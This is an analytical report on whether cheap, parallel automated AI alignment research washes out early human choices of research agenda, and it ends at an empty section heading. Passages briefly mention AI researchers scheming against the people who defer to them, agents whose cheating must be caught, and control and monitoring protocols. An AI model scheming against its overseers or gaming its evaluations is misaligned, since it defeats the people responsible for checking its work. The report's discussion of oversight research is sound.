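# Whether Abundant AI Research Labor Makes Early Human Choices of Research Agenda Matter Less

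## The question and the background it needs

AI alignment research is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and of checking that they do. Suppose the field has ten possible research agendas, each a line of research with its own problem, kind of method and standard of success. Humans have had enough researchers and money to develop only two. Then thousands of AI researchers become available, each able to propose ideas, run experiments and act on the results with little human direction. Does it still matter which two agendas the humans developed?

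Suppose human researchers pursued two of ten possible agendas before AI research labor became abundant. Their choice may not matter much, because with so much labor someone will try the other eight, and the field can move to one of those if it is better. But the AI researchers will also inherit the tests, literature, budgets and supervisors that grew up around the original two, and they may never move far from them. This matters to a funder choosing between agendas today. If the effect of the choice fades, the money may do more good elsewhere, but if it persists, it may last longer than the effect of anything else the funder does.

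### Agendas, automated researchers and parallel copies

Alignment research agendas differ in how people can check whether they are working. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates empirical alignment research, which people can check with experiments as in biology or physics, from conceptual alignment research, which people check mainly by thinking hard about the arguments. Researchers working on scalable oversight, for example, look for ways to use AI to help people evaluate output they could not evaluate alone, and experiments can show whether a technique helps. Predicting how a system far smarter than any human would reason about its own goals is closer to philosophy. Carlsmith would like AI to do both kinds of research, because human researchers are slow and scarce. If AI labor greatly speeds up work on more capable systems while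 safety work still depends on humans, he expects the humans to run out of time.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) divides AI research and development into generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analyzing the results. An automated researcher is an AI agent that does all of this with little human direction, whereas a chatbot that suggests hypotheses does only part of it. A company that has an automated researcher can run many at once, usually as instances of the same model, and these are the parallel copies in the question. Chan and colleagues note that numerous copies could work around the clock, much faster than people, for as long as there is computing power to run them.

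A small version of this already exists. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes an experiment the company had published in April. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude models worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared findings with agents working in parallel. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours, for roughly $18,000 of compute, or a little over $22 an hour.

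The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic deploys. The division of labor is more relevant to this report. Humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents designed every experiment. Humans therefore fixed two of the three parts of an agenda, the problem and what counts as success, while the agents searched freely among methods. In this case, the automated researchers worked within an agenda that humans had already chosen.

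### Four things that "matter less" can mean

An early choice is a decision that human researchers or funders take, before AI does most of the research, about which agendas to develop. To ask whether it matters is to compare histories. Take two versions of the field that are alike except that humans developed agendas 1 and 2 in one of them and agendas 3 and 4 in the other. Let the same automated researchers loose in both, and look at where alignment research ends up. The early choice matters to the extent that the end points differ, and it washes out to the extent that the difference fades as later research accumulates. Ten agendas allow 45 possible pairs, so complete washing out would mean that all 45 histories arrive at the same place. (They might also do so for dull reasons, for instance because none of the ten agendas works.)

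Suppose agenda 7 is the best of the ten and humans did not choose it. Their choice stops mattering only if the answer to each of four questions is yes.

1. Do the automated researchers try every direction? Some of them have to put real work into agenda 7. A thousand copies of one model might spread across all ten agendas. They might also all read the same literature, most of it about agendas 1 and 2, and propose a thousand variations on that.
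2. Does anyone recognize the best direction? Researchers, human or automated, keep or drop results by some evaluation criterion, which may be a score, a test or a considered judgment. A benchmark that people built to measure progress on agenda 1 may give excellent work on agenda 7 a mediocre mark.
3. Do resources follow it? A promising pilot study is a long way from a developed agenda. Money, human attention and research compute (the computing power for experiments, as distinct from the power that runs the automated researchers themselves) have to move away from projects that already have claims on them.
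4. Does this happen in time? Many people expect a crunch time, a short period in which AI does most alignment research and people make the most consequential decisions about it. If the field comes round to agenda 7 a year after those decisions, the early choice has had its effect. Carlsmith counts too little time among the ways to fail even for a field whose AI researchers match top human experts.

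Someone who says that AI will try everything has answered only the question about trying. The answer to any of the other questions could still be no. If each answer has an 80% chance of being yes, given that the earlier answers are yes, the chance of four yeses is 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

That arithmetic slightly overstates the case that early choices still matter. Each question has answers between yes and no, and a partial failure may do little harm. If resources reach agenda 7 three months late and the field has five years, the early choice has had an effect, but hardly one that matters. A better answer to one question can also mean a worse answer to another. Work on eight untested agendas uses up resources that could have gone into the one that looks best. This is the trade-off between exploration and exploitation, which formal models of search make precise.

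### Ord on the timing of labor

Long before any AI could do safety research, people were asking when it is worth doing. In a July 2014 essay, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord considered how the value of an hour's work depends on when it is done. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Ord found one effect that favors waiting and four that favor starting early.

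The effect that favors waiting is nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to know what form it will take or what would help. Ord imagines someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that AI was not the largest risk, that she had worked on the wrong part of it, that mainstream AI researchers were going to do the same work anyway, or that policy mattered more. Her choice was not foolish, but it relied on luck, and she could have directed the same hours better later on.

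Course setting, by contrast, favors acting early. If a movement is heading in the wrong direction, an earlier correction is worth more because it redirects more of the movement's effort. Ord's example is a community that trains specialists in one particular risk when it should be training generalists.

Self-improvement means lasting gains in ability that need little upkeep, such as an education, better time management or a more efficient organization. The earlier someone makes such a gain, the longer they benefit from it. Growth means work that increases the labor available later. Money invested at a few percent a year buys twice the labor after two or three decades, and Ord thinks an early hour spent recruiting people to a cause could well yield a hundred hours of later work. He adds that this sort of growth levels off once the most interested people have joined, and that growing too fast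 can change a movement's values or break it up.

Serial depth is the number of steps that must be done in order because each needs the result of the one before. Nobody can build the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth. If safety research has the same structure, adding workers near the deadline brings diminishing returns, and some of the work has to begin early. Ord was less certain of this effect than of any other. He did not know how many years ahead the work would have to start, and the examples he knew from business suggested a couple of years at most.

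Ord then wrote that it was "quite plausible" that specific research done now could have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. Early research could easily address the wrong risk, or take the wrong approach to the right one, and later researchers would have better tools. Early labor that produced growth or pointed people in a better direction could plausibly be worth ten times as much. If both guesses are relative to the same hour of later work, the two uses of an early hour differ in value by a factor of a hundred. No model or data supports these guesses, and Ord thought that quantitative work might improve on them. He also allowed for some specific research early on, because it can show whether a risk is credible, win academic respect for a field or give a young movement something concrete to support. In each of those cases, the research is valuable because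 it contributes to course setting, self-improvement or growth.

Ord's figure of one tenth compares the value of research hours at different dates. It does not measure how far an early decision steers the hours that come after it, so it does not settle how much early agenda choices matter. A funder who backs agenda 1 pays for specific research, whose value should be discounted heavily for nearsightedness, but the same grant also trains people, draws in newcomers and gets the field used to treating certain results as good. Ord thought these effects were worth more early. An early agenda could therefore determine the field's direction even if nobody uses its findings ten years later.

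Ord was also writing about human labor over decades. He cited a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading AI researchers, and concluded that most of the risk from AI lay 25 to 35 years away. Automated researchers change nearly every part of his account. An organization that can start another thousand copies of a model has less need to spend decades recruiting, which weakens the case for early growth. Serial depth, the effect he was least certain about, may become the most important one, because extra copies cannot start a step that depends on unfinished work. The implications for nearsightedness are less clear. Later researchers will know more, but if most of the research happens in a few months, they may learn it only shortly before they have to act on it.

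### How much research AI does now

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes public measures of how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the agents and where the computing power goes. According to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report published by KSL, the company estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development and collaborates with humans on more than 90%. Claude did not work fully autonomously on any part. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August, so in number, at least, the thousands of AI researchers in the opening example already exist.

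"Leads" has a fairly definite meaning, based on a scale Anthropic borrowed from the research institute Epoch AI, which had listed more than sixty tasks in AI research and development and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, explains that at level 4 the AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt and humans only supervise. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude assigned the levels. The share of tasks that Claude led had been under 1% in February.

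A company's model grading its own contribution is not ideal evidence, and the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is probably more trustworthy than the 26% figure itself. The estimate also covers all kinds of AI research. In one sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work, although KSL adds that the company classed work as capability research if it served both purposes equally. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* found that, overall, Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, as reported by AP (2026).

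OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, uses a different measure. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The company believed it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November, Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. That same month, staff at Epoch AI tried six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from their own jobs. None of the models met the standard for an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our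 latest work*.

AI agents contribute least to setting research agendas. OpenAI sorted its coding agents' output by type of work and found that every category grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the total. People at the company still set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

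## The case that cheap parallel research washes out early choices

A shortage of researchers was part of the reason humans could pursue only two agendas out of ten. Automated researchers end that shortage, and perhaps much of the need to choose. The strongest version of the argument that the effects of the choice will therefore fade has four premises and two steps that follow from them.

1. An attempt at a new direction becomes cheap.
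2. Parallel copies have no careers or reputations tied to an agenda.
3. Copies record their negative results and share them.
4. Later researchers know more than early ones.
5. So some copies try the neglected direction, since trying costs little and they have no stake in the old favorites.
6. So the field drops a favorite that turns out to be bad, since everyone can see the failures and understands them better than the people who chose it.

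If both steps hold, all 45 possible pairs of starting agendas lead to roughly the same result. The worry that resources will stay with the old favorites also matters less, because nobody has to move a budget to run a trial that costs almost nothing. But this applies only to a first trial, not to developing an agenda fully.

### What an attempt costs

Two Anthropic studies give an hourly cost for automated research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives about $22 per agent-hour for an April 2026 experiment on weak supervisors and strong models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), agents looked for training methods that reduce known failures such as deception. That study puts an agent at roughly $4 an hour and a human researcher at $150, though the three figures cover different things.

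| Figure | What it pays for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| $22 per agent-hour (April) | Use of the AI model, and computing power for the experiments | Human work on building the tests and catching cheats |
| $4 per agent-hour (August) | Use of the AI model only | The same human work, and the processor on which each method trained for about 30 minutes |
| $150 per hour (August) | A human researcher's pay | Computing power for experiments |

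The agent's $4 and the human's $150 both exclude the cost of experiments, so they can be compared directly as labor costs, and the agent is about 38 times cheaper. Comparing $22 with $150 would understate the agent's cost advantage, because the $22 includes computing power that the human would also need.

The premise is about attempts, though, rather than hours. In the August study, five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, at most 240 agent-hours, and produced roughly 150 scored methods. That is at most 1.6 hours, or $6.40 in model use, per method. The human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea at $150 an hour, or as much as $1,200. At these maximums, one human idea costs as much as nearly 190 machine attempts.

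Based on the April figures, a campaign of the same size on each of the eight neglected agendas would cost 8 × $18,000, or $144,000, which would pay a human researcher at the August rate for 24 forty-hour weeks. At that price, a shortage of labor seems unlikely to keep anyone from trying agenda 7. But both studies used small models that train in under two hours, on problems where a computer could score the result. An agenda that needs large models or has no agreed test would cost more, and nobody has published a comparable price for one.

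### Why copies might switch more easily than people

Someone who has spent five years on agenda 1 has papers, students and a grant renewal that depend on it, while an AI copy has none of these. The August agents started each round in a fresh session with a file of past attempts and their scores. On two of the ten failures, they switched to another family of training methods when that family performed better.

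A prompt can still tie a copy to an agenda more tightly than a career ties a person. Chen and colleagues gave some agents a human researcher's idea to start from, but told them to abandon it if something else clearly did better after a fair trial. Those agents scored about as well as agents that chose their own direction, which is what we would expect to see on a small scale if early choices wash out. However, the permission to abandon the idea may partly explain this result, and a company that wants progress on agenda 1 doesn't have to give its agents that permission.

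Human scientists mostly publish what worked, so their negative results often go unshared. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full account of the April experiment, Wen, Qiu and colleagues note that agents log every dead end by default. The next researcher can search the log to avoid repeating a failure, and developers can train future agents on it. Agents in the August study also had to write up each method before they saw its result, so they could not adjust their reasoning afterward.

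Shared records spread wrong conclusions as well as right ones. In the April experiment, approaches that used reinforcement learning (training by trial and error against a reward) mostly failed, and Wen and colleagues attributed this to the small models' limited abilities. The same approaches might work with larger models. If a thousand copies read only that reinforcement learning failed, they may all avoid a direction worth retrying.

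If early researchers are nearsighted, as Ord argues, later ones will know more. Steven Byrnes, in *"Endgame Safety" for AGI*, calls this a bad argument for moving resources from present safety research to the final stretch before very powerful AI. He grants that researchers will be better placed then in some ways, but says they will have very little time, because someone else will deploy such a system if they don't do so soon. This doesn't refute the premise, but it weakens the conclusion drawn from it, since researchers may know by then that agenda 7 is better and have no time to switch to it.

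A neglected agenda needs only one sponsor to get started. In the comments on *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a 2025 forum post by Vladimir_Nesov, the commenter johnswentworth argued that researchers outside the AI companies can use the best public models on their own agendas without persuading any company's leaders. On that view, ten outsiders with different agendas are enough to cover all ten. Another commenter, Lucas Teixeira, replied that the companies hold the compute and would put most of it into their own research once AI can automate research. If so, an outsider could start work on a neglected agenda but might be unable to keep up.

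### Volume in place of taste

A common objection to automated researchers is that current models lack research taste, a feel for which ideas will work before there is evidence either way. Anthropic replies that "the sheer volume of ideas might compensate". Agents that run many cheap experiments could stumble on what a researcher with excellent taste would have picked, and could also succeed in directions that such a researcher would have abandoned. If taste means only a knack for choosing directions that end up working, Wen and colleagues find it debatable whether research needs taste or just diversity. Their own taste was not a reliable guide in this experiment, since they had expected many of the agents' successful directions to fail.

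Some invented numbers show how volume could make up for taste. Suppose that one in five of a good researcher's ideas works, but only one in a hundred of a copy's. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The copies need 23 attempts to match a single human idea, and 230 for a 90% chance of success. At $6.40 each, 230 attempts cost about $1,500. The researcher would need 11 ideas for the same 90%, at a cost of up to $13,200. As a rule of thumb, using copies costs less per success if their ideas are cheaper by a larger factor than they are less likely to work. On the August figures, the copies' ideas are cheaper by a factor of near 190.

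The formula assumes that the attempts are independent. If 230 copies propose variations on one wrong idea, they have made something closer to one attempt than to 230. The formula also counts a success whether or not anyone recognizes it. Successes get harder to recognize as attempts multiply, because the top score among many noisy ones is partly luck. Chen and colleagues warn that their best result, the highest of about 150, is biased upward for this reason. They could check it with a separate test that the agents never saw, but many alignment agendas have no comparable check.

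Anthropic accepts much of this. It deliberately chose a problem with a single objective score, says that most alignment problems are messier, and expects the bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing ideas to evaluating them. So if the volume argument is right, early choices of method matter less, but early choices about what to measure could matter more, because they determine which of the 230 attempts anyone examines further.

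### Leaving the work for crunch time

Some people conclude from this that most of the relevant safety work will happen at crunch time and that most present work is marginal. In *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (2025), Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel reports hearing this now and then and suspects that people who repeat it lack ideas, but admits that it has a certain logic.

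Ajeya Cotra, who led technical AI safety grantmaking at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in 2024, holds a more careful version of this view. She gave it in *Every AI Company's Safety Plan is 'Use AI to Make AI Safe'* (2026), an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours. More than 80% of the funder's grant money was going to human salaries. She said AIs might be better than most of its human grantees within a few years, and that the money should then go mostly to AI labor. She expects these AIs to think faster than people and to understand the situation much better than anyone does now. She therefore thinks people should look for work where AIs will have the least advantage, such as building physical stockpiles against pandemics or developing ideas that take society years to absorb.

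Cotra also said that nobody should wait for crunch time before doing anything, and that crunch time might last only about 12 months without a deliberate slowdown. She supports the premises about cheap labor and better-informed researchers. A funder can agree with her on every point and still worry that the first two agendas will keep their influence over the field, which is a separate question.

A stronger version of the argument has AI choose the priorities as well. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes a strategy in which people hand AIs virtually all the work on aligned successor systems, along with the strategic decisions. AIs with that much authority could drop inherited research agendas without asking anyone. The strategy goes well only if the AIs are good at the work and are not scheming against the people who defer to them.

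Gietelink Oldenziel's two models show what the crunch-time view takes for granted. In the additive model, alignment needs a certain amount of research, and it makes no difference who does it. If humans do 10 units of work on agenda 7 in one history and 20 in another, and AI then adds 1,000 to each, the totals are 1,010 and 1,020. The early choice changes the total by about 1%, and more AI labor shrinks that difference further. In the multiplicative model, what AI produces depends on how well humans can direct and judge it. Multiplying the same numbers gives 10,000 and 20,000, and the second total stays double the first however much AI labor is added.

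Which of the two is closer to the truth probably depends on how long research will need human supervision. One commenter on the post doubts that supervision will be a bottleneck for long, and recommends working on scalable oversight now because progress there would help with whatever problem each researcher cares about most. This is a reasonable hedge, but it is also an early choice of agenda, and the commenter expects its effects to last.

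### Charbel-Raphaël on unfinished agendas

Vladimir_Nesov sees value in leaving AI researchers a half-finished agenda. There would be little point in doing so if early choices washed out. Some theoretical work, such as agent foundations (the general theory of what goal-directed agents are and how they reason), might take humans decades to make useful. Nesov argues that even a hopelessly incomplete version gives people something definite to give a capable AI. Without it, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment about what to study.

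Charbel-Raphaël, a commenter on the post, disagrees. He accepts that a half-finished paper on decision theory is better than nothing, but thinks that short timelines probably cut the usefulness of such research by a factor of 10. Hours spent on it are hours not spent on the safety of existing systems or on policy. He also asks how anyone can be sure that agent foundations points the right way. If it is flawed, giving it to future AIs might be harmful, "entrenching bad ideas", and people might do better to hand over less guidance of higher quality, perhaps about methods or verification. Finally, he wonders whether researchers who have invested in long-horizon theory like the argument because it justifies carrying on. (That suspicion, if fair, supports the premise that human careers keep agendas alive.)

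The factor of 10 is a guess, and it measures usefulness rather than influence. It is consistent with the washing-out argument, since a seed that hardly affects later research is not very useful. Charbel-Raphaël's objection to Nesov, that a flawed agenda could become entrenched, also counts against the washing-out argument. A flawed agenda can do lasting harm only if the AI researchers keep following it after they could have found something better, and in that case early choices persist.

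His two views are compatible. AI researchers might quickly find a good agenda on their own, so giving them one would help little, but they might still take a long time to recognize a bad one. Early choices would then matter mainly when they were wrong. The August agents that started from human ideas had no such trouble on average, but their score showed when an idea was doing badly, and agent foundations has no such score.

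### Which premises are open to test

Nearly all of the argument is empirical. An AI copy clearly has no career, but researchers would have to measure whether this makes it give up a bad idea. They would also have to test the argument's other claims.

- **Cheap attempts.** The two Anthropic prices hold for small models and automatic scores. A price for a campaign on an agenda with neither would show how far they extend.
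- **No attachment.** Experimenters could start agents on ideas already known to be poor, with and without permission to abandon them, and time how long they take to leave.
- **Shared failures.** When Chen and colleagues took away the agents' shared forum, the share of possible improvement they achieved fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. That was one run on one problem. It also leaves open whether agents with a forum wrongly abandon good directions.
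- **Better-informed successors.** People could record their rankings of the ten agendas now and compare them with rankings made after much more research. Large changes would support the premise, provided they came in time to act on.
- **Neglected directions get tried.** This is a matter of counting how many different directions parallel copies pursue when nobody assigns them.
- **Bad favorites get dropped.** The direct test is to start matched groups of agents from different agendas, give them the same resources, and see whether they end up in the same place.

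## The case that early choices keep steering automated research

When one input to research becomes abundant, the inputs that are still scarce determine which directions go forward. A company that can produce a thousand research proposals overnight still has to choose which ones get processor time, which results to believe and which of them a person will read. Humans designed most of the procedures for making these choices around agendas 1 and 2. Abundant labor gives companies more options, but it may not change how they choose among them.

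### Selection moves to the scarce inputs

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the arrival of human-level AI in terms of how fast two costs fall. The cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result cannot fall nearly as fast, because it depends on human time and experience. As the gap widens, people's capacity to check outcomes and take responsibility for them becomes the scarce resource.

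*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) identifies three things that determine how much AI speeds up a research field: the share of research tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks, and the strength of the bottlenecks. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and agents take over tasks that used to fill 90 of them. Agents ten times faster than people would cut the project to 19 days. Agents a thousand times faster would only cut it to just over 10, because people would still need 10 days for the remaining tasks.

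A bottleneck slows research, and it also steers research when more work arrives than can get through, because someone then has to choose. Suppose a safety team can read about 20 results a month and picks those that score highest on a measure it designed for agendas 1 and 2. Scores follow a bell curve, and work on agenda 7 scores half a standard deviation too low. When 40 results arrive each month, the team reads about 50% of those on agendas 1 and 2 and 31% of those on agenda 7. When AI agents submit 4,000 a month, it reads 1 in 200 of those on agendas 1 and 2 and about 1 in 950 of those on agenda 7. Results on agendas 1 and 2 thus go from being 1.6 times as likely to be read as those on agenda 7 to almost five times as likely.

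If agenda 7 supplies a tenth of the results throughout, the team goes from reading about one of its results a month to one every two or three months, even though agents are doing a hundred times as much work on it. These numbers are invented, but a small bias in any score that follows a bell curve has a larger effect as the cutoff gets stricter.

If AI reads the rest, a reviewer that learned from the same literature as the AI researchers may undervalue agenda 7 just as the team's score does. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* warns that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because blind spots that the systems share will spread. Human checkers may also become scarcer, since people learn to check expert work by first doing junior work, which AI is taking over. The paper recommends that humans set the aim, machines carry it out, and humans verify the result and take responsibility for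 it, which would leave people making choices at both the start and the end of the research.

Africa (2026) argues in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that the main bottleneck in alignment research is turning vague concerns into precise questions and deciding which ones matter. AI can help brainstorm precise versions of a concern, but people still have to judge whether a version captures what worried them. As execution gets easier, Africa expects researchers who set directions well to become much more valuable. The forecast covers at least the 18 months from March 2026, so even if it is right, it supports the case only until September 2027.

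### Nesov on handing agendas to AI

Vladimir_Nesov responds to a common worry that if powerful AI is only a few years away, research that needs decades is a waste of time. Nesov argues for leaving AI a half-finished agenda, and the argument depends on what people will be able to ask AI researchers to work on.

When capable AI researchers arrive, people will be able to give them only the directions that somebody has already described clearly enough. Any research done now adds a direction or makes an existing one clearer. If no direction has been described, the AI has to choose by its own judgment, which people may have little reason to trust at that point. Nesov therefore treats current human research as a kind of data for aligning the first automated research, because it records what human researchers thought worth pursuing. This resembles Ord's course setting, with AI researchers in place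 of a young movement.

The argument favors slow theory for two reasons. First, people can better direct an AI along a line of research when they understand it better, so even partial progress on a confusing subject improves their instructions. Second, the argument gives people a reason to pursue theory they would otherwise drop. Someone who expects powerful AI in three years already has a reason to work on interpretability, which studies what goes on inside a model, and AI control, which tries to keep a model from doing damage even if it is misaligned, because both could plausibly produce useful results soon. Agent foundations and decision theory won't produce useful results that early, but the prospect of AI finishing the work makes them worth starting. Nikola Jurkovic, commenting on Nesov's post, similarly concluded that projects consisting mostly of engineering should wait until engineering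 is cheap.

All this removes an objection to slow theory, but it doesn't show that theory is worth more than the alternatives. Another commenter, Mis-Understandings, suggested that the most important things to hand over are a way to verify an approach and some evidence about whether it will ultimately work. By that standard, even a deep theory is a poor thing to hand over if it is half-finished and has neither.

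The commenter Kajus noted that the whole plan depends on trusting the AI that takes up the work. A written agenda reduces the trust required, because people no longer rely on the AI to pick the problem, though they still rely on it to work on the problem honestly.

Experiments give the argument some support. Wen and colleagues compared nine agents that were each given a different broad direction with nine that were given none, and the directed team improved faster and finished higher. In their development runs, broad directions also worked much better than a large pool of specific ideas Claude had written beforehand. So a loose instruction can change what automated researchers achieve. But writing a broad direction takes an afternoon, and if that is enough, years of human theory may add little. Agent foundations may be different, because an agent starting from only a phrase has much less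 published work to draw on when filling in the details.

The agents that Chen and colleagues ran depended heavily on existing literature. When they worked on sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with users against the truth, 98% of their methods followed an approach from a single 2023 paper. Without the initial literature review, they achieved 20.7% of the possible improvement, down from 29.4% with it, though each figure comes from a single run. The agents that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than the rest, but both groups had read the same literature, so the comparison doesn't show that agents could do without earlier human research. If the literature already serves as the handed-over agenda Nesov describes, an extra page of advice may add little.

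### When later AI work would dwarf early work

The case against doing such research now is that later AI will do so much more of it. *Which questions can't we punt* argues this for AI strategy, the study of how the transition to advanced AI might go and what people should do about it. It recommends concentrating on decisions that people must make before the capacity for strategy research reaches 100 times today's level. Its guess is that this will happen in about five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15 years. Most questions that matter only after that can wait, apart from a little low-effort work as a hedge.

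A commenter replied that nobody knows which topics will get the extra work, and quantified the uncertainty. Let *p* be the chance that AI later does more than 100 times as much work on a topic, which leaves the early work with less than 1% of its value. Otherwise, there is no appreciable extra work and the early work keeps its full value. The expected value of the early work is then roughly 1 − *p* of the original, which is half at *p* = 50% and about a tenth at 90%. Charbel-Raphaël's guess that short timelines make long-horizon research ten times less useful would match the 90% case.

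A commenter found it hard to be more than 90% confident for many topics. The AI boom might happen inside a company that doesn't do that kind of work, AI might improve more slowly at conceptual thinking than at engineering, or people might need the answer sooner than they expected. One author thought higher confidence was often reasonable, and suggested that people before the Industrial Revolution could have predicted that humanity would have far more capacity to think about space strategy before anyone went to the moon.

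In the calculation, early work is valuable as insurance in case the AI work fails to arrive. Nesov's argument is about the case where the AI work does arrive and someone has to direct it. The value of early research in that case depends on how human and AI work combine.

### Adding and multiplying

The two models in Gietelink Oldenziel's *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* give opposite answers. Write *H* for human research, *A* for AI research and *R* for the result. As formulas, the models are:

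- Additive: *R* = *H* + *A*
- Multiplicative: *R* = *H* × *A*

One more unit of *H* adds 1 to the result in the additive model and *A* in the multiplicative one. If people have put five years into agenda 7 and *A* is 10, a sixth year raises the additive total from 15 to 16 and the multiplicative total from 50 to 60. Gietelink Oldenziel also uses a factor of ten to describe what human expertise gained today would be worth at crunch time, though nobody has measured that factor.

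*H* stands for somewhat different things in the two formulas. In the one that adds, it means research findings, and in the one that multiplies, it means people's ability to direct and judge AI work. A reader asked whether this implied that present safety research is mainly useful for training researchers. Gietelink Oldenziel had not meant that, and thought both the training and the findings were significant.

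Neither formula accounts for when the human work happens. If people could gain their sixth year of understanding during crunch time, it would be worth as much then as now. Starting early matters only if understanding can't be acquired quickly. That is probably true of most expertise, although AI tutors might speed up learning. It is also true of some data. In a comment on Nesov's post, avturchin pointed out that research on aging needs measurements of very slow processes, so the longer people have been collecting them, the more data a later AI will have.

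Under the multiplicative model, an early choice among several agendas can persist even when everyone knows it was wrong. Adding a factor *q* for how promising each agenda is gives *R* = *q* × *H* × *A*. If agenda 7 is five times as promising as agenda 1, but people have ten years of understanding of agenda 1 and only one year of agenda 7, each unit of AI work yields 1 × 10 = 10 on agenda 1 and 5 × 1 = 5 on agenda 7, so a sensible director assigns the AI to agenda 1. Agenda 7 becomes the better choice only after people have spent more than another year learning it. Crunch time will be over by then if it lasts about 12 months, as Cotra expects without a deliberate slowdown. In an additive model with the same *q*, the director would move everything to agenda 7 on the first day.

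The multiplier can also be negative. One commenter finds language models useful only for questions he or she can almost answer already, because wrong answers are then easy to spot and right ones quick to check. The commenter also suspected that the tools make things worse for some people. If so, a supervisor with confused ideas about agenda 1 could do more damage with stronger AI.

### The reply about overseeing AI in general

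The commenter who recommended scalable oversight as a help with every problem compared it with studying a favorite problem directly and later supervising AI work on it, as a professor supervises graduate students. The commenter's definition of scalable oversight included monitoring a model's written reasoning and internal activity, control protocols, formal verification, and debate between models. The commenter expected work on oversight to do more even for the favorite problem, because better oversight lets people deploy more powerful models at the same chance of catastrophe, while expert supervisors may soon stop being the bottleneck. Carlsmith supports the focus on oversight by arguing that automated empirical researchers could do a huge amount of work testing and improving ways to evaluate AI output, which would then help automate conceptual research, where evaluation is harder.

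Gietelink Oldenziel replied that "the same chance of catastrophe" has no real meaning when experts' estimates of AI doom run from 99% to 0.0001%, and that estimating it properly would take the kind of fundamental research the commenter wanted to put second. The commenter answered that the relevant chance is only that of one model causing one kind of catastrophe under one deployment plan, after extensive testing. If even that can't be measured, a company can ask whether its safety team is equally worried about two plans. The company could act on the answer, but it would be relying on the judgment of a few people, which is one of the scarce inputs this case is about.

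Oversight can go into the formula as another factor, *s*, for how much of the AI's ability people can safely use: *R* = *q* × *H* × *A* × *s*. Doubling *s* doubles the output of all ten agendas, while doubling *H* on agenda 7 helps only agenda 7, which is a good reason to prefer oversight when unsure which agenda is best. But doubling *s* doesn't change how the agendas rank. In the example above, agenda 1 goes from 10 to 20 and agenda 7 from 5 to 10, so the director still picks agenda 1. Agenda 1 loses its lead if the other part of the reply is right and AI soon needs no expert supervisors, because *H* then drops out of the formula.

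The commenter's list of what to work on before crunch time began with oversight, followed by problems that AI will struggle to speed up, such as very conceptual work and policy. It ended with problems that are hard to accelerate now but that a few years of human effort could make easy to accelerate, such as the theoretical program of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. This last item is a concession that comes close to Nesov's argument. Both sides accept that, for some agendas, what AI can do later depends on what people do first, but they disagree about how many agendas are like that.

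### Where the influence would come from

The view that early choices persist relies on four scarce inputs. The first is compute for experiments. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), based on interviews with five AI-company researchers, predicts that compute will remain a bottleneck even with 900 times the cognitive labor, so whoever controls it decides which agendas get a proper test. The second is time, which gives agendas with a head start an advantage because some steps have to wait for earlier ones and the big decisions may come before a late starter is ready. The third is evaluation criteria, since those that people wrote for the first agendas determine which later results count as progress. The fourth is human attention, because people attend most easily to agendas they already understand, whether or not the leaders of AI companies have to approve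 each new direction.

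## What the theory of exploration and exploitation predicts

Economists, statisticians and philosophers have built mathematical models of the trade-off between exploration (testing untried options) and exploitation (backing the current favorite). In these models, a few assumptions about tests, time and rewards determine whether an early mistake about a research agenda disappears completely or lasts forever.

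### Weitzman's boxes

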